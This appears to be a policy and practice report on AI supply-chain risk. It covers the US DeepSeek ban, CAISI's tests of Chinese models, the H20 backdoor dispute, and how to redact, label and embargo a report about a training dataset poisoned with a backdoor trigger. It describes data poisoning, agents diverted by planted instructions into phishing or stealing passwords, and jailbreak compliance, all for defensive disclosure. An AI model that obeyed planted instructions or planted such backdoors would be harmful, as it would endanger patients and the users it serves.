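| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | The app | No |
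| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Possibly the weights | Yes, if it is true |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | The model's content | Yes |

Only the last two grounds could apply to a downloaded copy, and the department based its malware claim on the research on the iPhone app. The app's poor code is a good reason to keep it off government phones, but it is hardly evidence about the model's weights. CyberScoop also points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

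The order nevertheless covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Gabrielle Hempel of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that this raises significant questions about provenance and compliance. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, couldn't tell whether the phrase covers only products that call DeepSeek's service or every program written with a DeepSeek model's help. It also reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought it excessive to include models hosted in the United States, since hosting them there removes most of the data risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders, which give no reasons and define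 the forbidden products differently.

The department was also slow to publish the order, which took effect when Mullin signed it but did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline had passed four weeks before publication.

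Suppose the clinic's base model came from DeepSeek and the clinic sorted messages under contract for a civilian agency. If the contract had the usual clause, the clinic would have to make a reasonable inquiry into whether it used a DeepSeek product and, within three business days of finding one, report it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It would then have ten business days to describe what it had done about the problem. The clinic could complete the inquiry in a minute by checking the "derived from" row in its record. Without a government contract, it could keep using the model.

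Other governments have acted on similar grounds. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices in early 2025, and New York's governor cited surveillance and censorship, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists bans for officials in Belgium, Italy and Taiwan, and restrictions in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that China's foreign ministry objects to what it calls the over-generalisation of national security.

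### Proposals to restrict all Chinese models

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend this approach from one company to whole countries. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in June 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would publish and update a list of AI systems from "foreign adversaries", a legal category that includes China and Russia. Agencies would have to stop using the listed systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A supplier could get off the list by showing that no foreign adversary controls it.

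The bill has not become law. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that, as of August 2026, the only standalone AI law Congress had passed in its current term was one on deepfakes and "revenge porn". If the bill is still pending when the term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats will hold both chambers of that Congress, according to the election results in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

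A House inquiry has also argued for much the same ban. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened it on 29 April 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb used models from Alibaba for customer support, and Anysphere had built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

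In its final report, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use and hard to track, and that their behaviour and security could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data through the models. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all the evidence.

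In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and points out that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. This is a fair criticism of the public part of the report. The report also criticizes Chinese developers for training their models on answers extracted from American ones. That may have harmed the American companies, but it gives users of the Chinese models no reason to think the files are dangerous.

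The report's twelve recommendations include banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None is law yet, but the threat of restrictions may already be having an effect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that a general ban on private use would be harder because it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. He and another analyst preferred setting procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks.

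### What the US government's tests measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published findings of that kind. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, and its main results answer quite different questions:

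| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Instructions planted in an agent's material try to divert it from the user's task | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey as those using leading US models, on average |
| Security | Plainly malicious requests, with a common trick for getting round refusals | R1-0528 complied with 94%, the US models with 8% |
| Content | Questions that invite inaccurate Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the US models |
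| Performance | Software engineering and cybersecurity tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | 13 performance benchmarks | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |

The first row matters most to an organisation that gives a model access to its systems. In CAISI's simulations, diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out passwords. The clinic's model only rates messages, so it can't do any of this, but a patient might be able to write a message that manipulates it into giving a higher rating. The second row is mainly about misuse by the person typing.

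None of the results shows a backdoor. A model that obeys instructions planted by anybody is weakly defended, most likely because its developer put less work into resisting such attacks. The political slant in some answers is more plausibly deliberate, since Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political speech, but a slanted answer about Taiwan doesn't make a model unsafe for sorting medical messages. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English, so the severity of this fault also depends on the language in which people use the model.

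There are two other reasons to be cautious about CAISI's DeepSeek results. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which goes well beyond what a comparison of seven models can show. The results also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek had reached version V4.1 by October 2026, according to ITPro, and a developer can improve a model's resistance to planted instructions from one version to the next, but an order against the company covers every version, including any improved ones.

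### China's complaint about the H20

China has made the same kind of accusation against an American supplier. NVIDIA designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. In July 2025, NVIDIA announced that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

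The regulator gave two reasons. American legislators had called for exported chips to include location tracking, and unnamed American experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice contained no test result, no firmware version and no description of how a backdoor would work. The first reason is slight evidence against a backdoor, because the legislators would have had little need to demand tracking if the chips already had it.

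NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that hackers would benefit from any built-in kill switch. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption that officials could access, in which researchers found flaws. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA hasn't built one. The company published no independent examination of the H20, and hardware attestation can't establish whether the chip has a backdoor.

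Neither side gave the public any evidence it could check. The regulator could have published a suspicious network message from an H20, if it had one. NVIDIA had a harder task, because testing cannot prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. NVIDIA could still have let an outside laboratory inspect the design and firmware, which would have made its denial more credible.

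### Acting on origin or on evidence

The best argument for acting on a component's origin is that tests can miss a backdoor, so it is reasonable to ask who would have had a motive to plant one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models from distrusted suppliers and 0.1% of other models contain a backdoor, and that a test finds 80% of backdoors. After a clean test, the chance of a backdoor is about 0.2% for a model from a distrusted supplier and 0.02% for any other. The test reduces both risks about fivefold, but the first model is still ten times as likely to have a backdoor. The argument depends on the initial difference between suppliers, and no public evidence gives a figure for it.

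Legal compulsion is a stronger reason to list a hosted service as untrusted than to list downloaded weights. A government that can give DeepSeek orders can read what users send to the company's servers tomorrow, and nobody outside could detect it. It can't change a model file that the clinic downloaded last year. It could have ordered a backdoor before the release, or might order one in the next version, but the clinic can stay on the revision it has tested.

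Cost is another reason to act early. According to the House report, a congressional committee warned in 2012 about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. Replacing a model can be much easier than replacing a telephone mast, particularly if the user has kept the fine-tuning data. But a company that has built its own product on a Chinese model, as Anysphere did, may have to repeat a lot of work.

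The argument for judging each component is that, at least with open weights, people can test the model on their own tasks and run it offline. DoorDash told the House inquiry that it checks hashes, permits only secure file formats and treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. These precautions limit the damage from an undetected backdoor, and they work just as well when the model comes from a trusted supplier.

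Supplier lists also miss a lot. Cursor's users saw an American product under its own name, which would not match an entry for Moonshot. A third party can rename or merge a listed company's model, and an undeclared derivative's documentation may not mention its parent. The order against DeepSeek tries to cover derivatives, but an agency can enforce that only where someone has recorded the ancestry. No list of companies would have helped with revision 14, whose planted records came from an unknown contributor to a public dataset.

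On balance, origin is reason enough to keep sensitive data away from an online service, because the user can't inspect what happens on the supplier's servers. For weights that run locally, it is a reason to test more thoroughly and give the model fewer privileges, and perhaps to choose another model where a hidden fault could kill people. Because origin isn't evidence of a compromise, organisations that pass on supplier restrictions should keep them out of the field that marks a component as "affected". If the clinic's base model did come from DeepSeek, its record could read: "Supplier restricted for US civilian agencies by order 2026-01; next review due by July 2027; no fault found in these four files."

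## Handling reports that are too sensitive to publish

Anyone may read the maintainer's advisory, which names revision 14 and gives instructions for users. The clinic's full report needs more care because it contains the trigger phrase, which any reader could type into a message. Other reports contain passwords, patients' details or clues to an informant's identity. The sender has to work out what each recipient needs to act, and leave out the rest.

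### What to remove

| What the report contains | The danger in sharing it | What to take out | What lets recipients act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working trigger | Readers can set off the backdoor | The phrase and the test messages | Hashes of the affected files and records |
| Live credentials | Readers can log in | The password or key | The account, the system it opens and the dates of exposure |
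| Personal data | It harms the people concerned and may break privacy law | Names and real messages | Invented examples that show the same fault |
| Illegal images | Possessing or sending them may be a crime | The images and any links to them | Hashes, sent to bodies that may lawfully handle them |
| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how a product works | Lists of training data, settings, source code | The affected component, its version and its hash |
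| Intelligence sources | The intruder learns who is watching, and how | How and when the agency found out | What to search for, and how sure the agency is |
| Legal exposure | Customers or regulators may use the report against its author | Speculation about who was to blame | Dates, versions and test results |

Deleting a stolen password from a report doesn't make the password safe, because the thief still has it. The owner has to cancel it before anyone redacts the report. This comes up often, since intruders look for credentials. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), an intruder at Hugging Face reached service credentials, among other things.

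Recipients lose more when an intelligence source is removed from a report. A hospital that receives only a file hash from an agency can search for the file, but it can't judge whether the agency is right. A stated confidence level helps, though the hospital still has to take it on trust.

Triggers are the hardest details to hide. Revision 14 is public, so anyone with a copy can use the published hashes to find the 250 records and read the phrase, just as the clinic could. They can also find the records without the hashes, by comparing revision 14 with the cleaned revision 15. Leaving the phrase out of a notice will stop a casual attacker, but not someone willing to spend an hour looking for it.

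### Traffic Light Protocol labels

Once the sender has decided what to include, a label can tell recipients how far they may pass it on. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of such labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 2.0 has four colours, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Who may receive the information | If the clinic received a report with this label |
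|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender gave it to | The head of IT couldn't show it to her own staff |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Her staff could use it, but she couldn't tell the second clinic that runs the model |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need it | She could tell the second clinic, if it is a client |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | She could send it to a closed mailing list for hospitals |
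| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | She could put it on the clinic's website |

The labels work by agreement. They don't encrypt anything, and recipients are legally bound to follow them only if a contract or statute requires it. A recipient who wants to share more widely than a label allows has to ask the sender. The labels cover only who may see the information, so a sender who wants recipients to hold off blocking an intruder's address, to avoid alerting the intruder, has to state that separately.

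A label that is too strict can do as much harm as one that is too loose. If the clinic marked its report TLP:RED, the maintainer couldn't forward it to other users, and people would keep training on revision 14. One solution is to label parts separately. The maintainer's advisory is TLP:CLEAR, but the separate file of 250 hashes it refers to can be TLP:AMBER.

### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

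The US government has written instructions for reports of this kind. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, dated 14 January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. Companies share it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's group for working with companies and other governments.

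A partner emails the JCDC or fills in an encrypted web form. CISA triages the report, analyses it, adds what it knows from elsewhere and removes details that identify the sender. It may then pass the result to companies, other agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, as far as the TLP label allows. It may also notify victims or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers.

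The playbook's checklist has nine groups of questions:

| Group | Examples of what CISA asks for | The sensitive part, in the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident or vulnerability, CVE number, source, confidence | None |
| Detection | Hashes, addresses, times, sample attack | The planted records |
| System vulnerabilities | Known flaws in use, public demonstrations | None |
| Affected AI | Model name, version and source; software; settings | The clinic's settings |
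| Victims | Sector, location, harm, number of users | Patients who waited too long |
| Wider effects | Supply chain, business operations, data provenance | Which other clinics use the model |
| Mitigations | Whether there is a fix, such as a rollback | None |
| Attacker | Identity, techniques, confidence | A guess that may accuse an innocent contributor |
| Technical data | The adversarial prompt and the model's response | The trigger phrase |

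CISA accepts incomplete answers and asks partners to share "early and often", which is sensible because the cause of a fault in a model may take weeks to establish. But it asks them to use its vulnerability form, not email, to send any attack demonstration that isn't widely known. The clinic's trigger phrase and test messages fit this description.

The checklist suits reports of malware better than reports of poisoned data. It has entries for a model's name, version and design, but none for a dataset's revision or hash. The nearest entry is "data provenance", which is listed as an example of supply-chain effects. The clinic would have to add the revision and hash, the most useful facts in its report, without being asked for them.

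The playbook also excludes AI safety issues, which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells organisations to handle them through their own procedures. The clinic's case involves both security and safety. Planting the records was an attack on a computer system, but the main concern is that a patient with chest pain might wait six hours. CISA should be able to take the report as a security matter, but the clinic can't assume that anyone there will warn other hospitals about the danger to patients.

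CISA promised periodic updates, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. The agency's role has also become less certain. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the government's new AI task force, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

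### The PyTorch case

One of the playbook's case studies is a December 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. PyTorch's newest test version required a helper package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public registry PyPI, and Python's installer downloaded that copy instead of the project's. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the test version on Linux with that installer received the malicious package.

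If a program then loaded it, it collected the computer's name, its environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent this data out disguised as web address lookups.

PyTorch's developers renamed their own package and put a harmless placeholder under the old name on PyPI. Their public notice gave the dates, the hash of the malicious file, the address that received the data, a command to check for the package, and instructions for removing it. They also said the stable version was unaffected.

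Very little of this information needed protection. Once the developers controlled the name on PyPI, a reader of the notice couldn't repeat the attack, and every detail helped victims. The sensitive information was on the victims' machines. A company reporting its own infection would have to cancel the keys the package had taken and say which ones they were, without including the keys themselves.

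The clinic's maintainer can't neutralise the attack so completely, because the phrase will still work on models already trained on revision 14.

### LAION-5B and evidence that nobody may pass on

Sometimes a recipient can't lawfully receive the evidence. LAION-5B, a public dataset from the German non-profit LAION, contained about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

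Thiel couldn't download and view the suspect images, because possessing them is a crime. He used the dataset's own scores for unsafe content to choose candidates and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse material. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so it can match copies that an ordinary file hash would miss. Thiel also searched for images that resembled the matches, to find new material that wasn't in the database.

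This produced 3,226 suspected entries. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine such images, helped check the entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working by 2023 and hash matching finds only images that are already catalogued.

Thiel reported the links to the Canadian centre and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. He didn't publish them, because a list would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION withdrew the whole dataset within days.

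In August 2024 LAION issued a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links by matching the dataset against links and image hashes from the Canadian centre, the Stanford researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, without having to view the images. Developers with an old copy could clean it by keeping only the links that also appeared in the new version, so nobody had to send them a list of the bad ones. Comparing the two versions reveals what LAION removed, but by its figures the new dataset is about 300 million links smaller, which makes the 2,236 hard to pick out. The clinic's maintainer cannot hide the 250 planted records this way, because they are the only difference between revisions 14 and 15.

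Reissuing the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if they lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, but other people had copies and some uploaded them again. It is uncertain how much the illegal images affected the model, because it could also have learned to combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. Checking what the model could generate was a problem for its owners, because it might have meant creating illegal images.

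The procedure worked because specialised bodies could hold the evidence, confirm it and give out hashes. No comparable bodies seem to exist for other dangerous AI evidence, such as triggers for models used in hospitals.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Fear of lawsuits keeps many reports private even when their content is harmless. The main American remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency with the same initials. It covers sharing between companies as well as with the government. Law firms describe its main provisions in similar terms, among them Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026):

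- Companies can share protected information with each other without breaking antitrust law, and have protection from lawsuits over sharing it and over monitoring their own systems.
- Shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain it from an agency.
- A company doesn't lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing.
- The government may use the information only for limited purposes. CISA's playbook adds that regulators can't use it for enforcement.

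The statute lets agencies use the information for cybersecurity and against certain serious crimes, including threats to life and the sexual exploitation of children, although Perkins Coie gives only cybersecurity as the permitted purpose.

These protections have conditions. A company that shares with the federal government gets the liability protection by using the Department of Homeland Security's process for this purpose, so the clinic should check that its channel qualifies before sending anything. It must also remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't override contracts, so if the clinic had promised its cloud provider not to disclose faults in the rented machines, that promise would still bind it.

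### Whether evidence about AI qualifies

The Act protects only two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of attack, a security vulnerability or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The playbook confirms that information about AI is covered if it meets one of these definitions, and otherwise isn't. It doesn't work through examples, and no court seems to have ruled on a poisoned dataset. The answers below follow from the definitions:

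| Information | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of a weight file that an intruder altered | Very probably | It identifies an unauthorised change to information on a computer |
| The altered 14-gigabyte file itself | Doubtful | The hash is normally enough to identify it |
| Hashes of the 250 planted records | Probably | They identify an attempt to make a system give wrong results |
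| The trigger phrase | Probably | It describes how to exploit the backdoor |
| A filter that blocks messages containing the phrase | Very probably | It is a defensive measure |
| A patient's real message | No, in most cases | Nobody needs it to recognise the threat |
| The nationality of a model's developer | No | It describes a company, not a threat |

The Act less clearly covers the poisoned records than the altered file. It defines a threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorised" effort to harm a system or its information, and whoever planted the records may have had permission to contribute to the dataset. The better reading is that permission to contribute doesn't include permission to sabotage other people's models, but a lawyer for the other side could dispute this. If the records came from a faulty import, there would have been no attack, and the clinic would have to argue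 that a dataset can have a "security vulnerability", which the Act defines in terms of hardware, software, processes and procedures.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, takes a similar view of the Act as a whole. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argues that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model. The Act does have a gap here, because it excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

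### The Act's expiry on 11 December

At the time of writing the Act is in force, but Congress has not extended it beyond 11 December 2026. It has already lapsed twice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ended, and the Act lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again for a few days |
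| 3 February 2026 | The president signed an extension to 30 September, which also covered the earlier gaps |
| 2 September 2026 | A temporary funding law extended it to 11 December |

None of these extensions changed the definitions. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) confirms this for the February law, which changed only the expiry date.

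Most of Congress seems to want a long renewal. The House put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. The House provision, Section 1706, would also define AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any long renewal to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's leading Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act for ten years, and told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment". According to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026),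 the Trump administration wants a plain extension, as do 35 business groups that wrote to the negotiators on 1 November.

The defence bill is the most likely route for an extension. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the final text within days, so it wasn't yet public whether Section 1706 had survived. Another temporary funding law could also include a short extension, as earlier ones did. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, but that is three weeks after this deadline.

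The effect of another lapse is less clear. Associations lobbying for renewal warned in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that it would put at risk Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the 2025 lapse appeared to have had little effect on sharing, and Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that weren't sharing yet. That seems the more likely harm, and most AI developers, dataset maintainers and small clinics aren't sharing yet.

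If the report is ready, the clinic should share it before the deadline. The Act will continue to protect information shared under it before it expires. If the Act lapses first, the clinic could still send the report, but should ask a lawyer beforehand and remove anything recipients don't need.

### How long to keep a report quiet

An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding private until a set date, so that people can protect themselves first. Embargoes on software flaws are usually fairly long. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a supplier 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US research centre that handles such reports, has long given 45 days. NVIDIA and the large cloud companies had almost four months' notice before the GPUThor paper came out.

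These periods allow for writing, testing and distributing a patch. AI components need different ones, depending on who has to do what:

- **A poisoned dataset:** days. The maintainer can withdraw the revision in minutes, and users can take their models off risky work the same day. They don't need to finish retraining before the public hears.
- **A backdoor in a base model:** perhaps several weeks, if the developer has to train a replacement and nobody seems to be using the trigger.
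- **Malware in a model file:** no delay beyond the time it takes to confirm it, because every download can infect another machine.
- **Stolen weights:** as long as investigators need to close the intruder's route, provided that they have checked the original weights for changes. Users have nothing to do in the meantime.

In the clinic's case, the person who planted the phrase already knows it. Secrecy limits the number of possible attackers, but it also leaves hospitals relying on a model that this person can manipulate. Since a simple precaution is available, a week of secrecy seems about right.

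Embargoes may become shorter. In Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026), Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that the usual ways of handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, won't keep up with the number that people now find. AI tools also make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. But a shorter deadline helps only if the supplier can meet it, and a volunteer who maintains a dataset in the evenings may be unable to handle ten reports at once.

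The order in which people are warned should depend on what they can do about the problem. The maintainer should hear first because only the maintainer can withdraw the revision. Next come users whose models could injure someone, then other known users, and finally the public. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but a short list favours large organisations, as it did with GPUThor. A sector's information sharing centre (ISAC) can reduce this unfairness by passing a warning to small members that the maintainer doesn't know about.

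If the report leaks, the sender should stop treating the embargo as binding. The maintainer should publish the prepared notice the same day, even if some users haven't acted, because attackers can now read details that most defenders still can't. It should send every earlier recipient the same update at the same time, and correct mistakes in the leaked version, since people will already be acting on it. Finding out who leaked the report can wait. To avoid an argument under pressure, the sender should state at the start that the embargo will end early if the phrase appears in public or there is evidence that somebody is using it.

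### Three versions of the clinic's report

The clinic sends its report to the maintainer on 7 September, a week before the public advisory. It marks the full version TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which bars the maintainer from forwarding it. To keep this restriction from delaying the warning, the clinic also attaches a shorter version that the maintainer may forward to other users, and agrees to the wording of a public version.

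| Part of the report | For the maintainer, 7 September, TLP:AMBER+STRICT | For other known users, 9 September, TLP:AMBER | For the public, 14 September, TLP:CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Revision 14, with its commit and file hash | The same | The same |
| Planted records | Full text and 250 hashes | 250 hashes | Their number, and that all are rated "not urgent" |
| Trigger phrase | In full | **Removed**; users can read it in their own copies | **Removed** |
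| Test result | 7 of 100 emergencies rated urgent, against 96 without the records | The same | The same |
| Test messages and training settings | All 100 messages and the full settings | How to build such a test; **the clinic's settings removed** | **Removed** |
| Who found it | The clinic, with a contact in its IT department | **"One user of the dataset"** | **"One user of the dataset"** |
| Who planted the records | Unknown; please keep the upload logs | Unknown | Unknown |
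| Patients | No real messages | No real messages | No real messages |
| What to do | Withdraw revision 14, keep a copy as evidence and prepare revision 15 | Take affected models off urgent messages now; search for the hashes | Take affected models off urgent messages; fine-tune again with revision 15 |
| End of the embargo | 14 September, or at once if the phrase becomes public | The same | None |

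Every version includes the revision, the test result and the instruction to take the model off urgent messages, so even readers of the public notice can protect patients the same day. The public notice leaves out the easy way to find the 250 records. A hospital that the maintainer didn't know about can ask for the hash file, but the maintainer will have trouble telling a real hospital from an impostor.

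The maintainer should wait until 14 September to release revision 15, because comparing it with revision 14 would reveal the phrase. After that date, restricting the hashes will give less protection each day but still slow down users who need them. The maintainer could therefore relabel the file TLP:CLEAR in the update due on 21 September, by which time known users will have had twelve days to stop using their models for urgent messages.

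## Choosing where to report

The clinic has three versions of its report and one obvious recipient, the dataset's maintainer. It may also want to reach hospitals that the maintainer doesn't know about, or find somebody who can act if the maintainer never answers. The United States has two voluntary channels specifically for AI and plans for two more. Separately, several laws require some organisations to report some incidents.

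The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a body set up by the largest AI developers, distinguishes sharing from reporting in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Sharing is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, in which everyone gives and receives information. Reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. The brief warns that an authority able to receive reports may have nobody to act on them.

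### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The FMF's members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about three kinds of problem, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities** that compromise the safety, security or intended working of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Examples include data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
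- **Threats**, meaning attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them. Members can share details of suspected attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help someone develop biological weapons or attack computer networks.

This information goes only to the members, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use it for nine purposes listed in the agreement, including detecting threats, testing models and fixing their own vulnerabilities, but not for commercial purposes. If an intruder altered Anthropic's weights, Anthropic could tell its five competitors which addresses and methods the intruder had used, and they could search their own logs the same day.

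Outsiders know little about the results. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models. It didn't give the number of reports or an example of a compromised component. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's use unclear, and the update only partly answers that criticism. The FMF can't publish confidential reports, but it could publish a yearly count for each category without exposing anyone.

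The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share it with governments. Neither plan would open its information-sharing agreement to a clinic or a volunteer who maintains a dataset. The FMF told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory reporting, according to its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A member that warns its competitors still has to file any report the law requires.

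### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Existing ISACs each cover one sector, such as health or banking, but Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that this would be the first to cover a technology used in all of them. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

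Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that month that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timetable. He described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There was still no sign of a launch in mid-November.

The AI-ISAC that the government is planning shares its name with a private organisation, which announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). Somebody searching for the government's centre may find the private one, so anyone with a sensitive report should check who would receive it.

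### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the Treasury to work with other agencies and willing companies to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", check the results, and help distribute patches. If five companies scan the same library with the same AI model, its maintainer may receive five reports of one bug, which a clearinghouse could merge.

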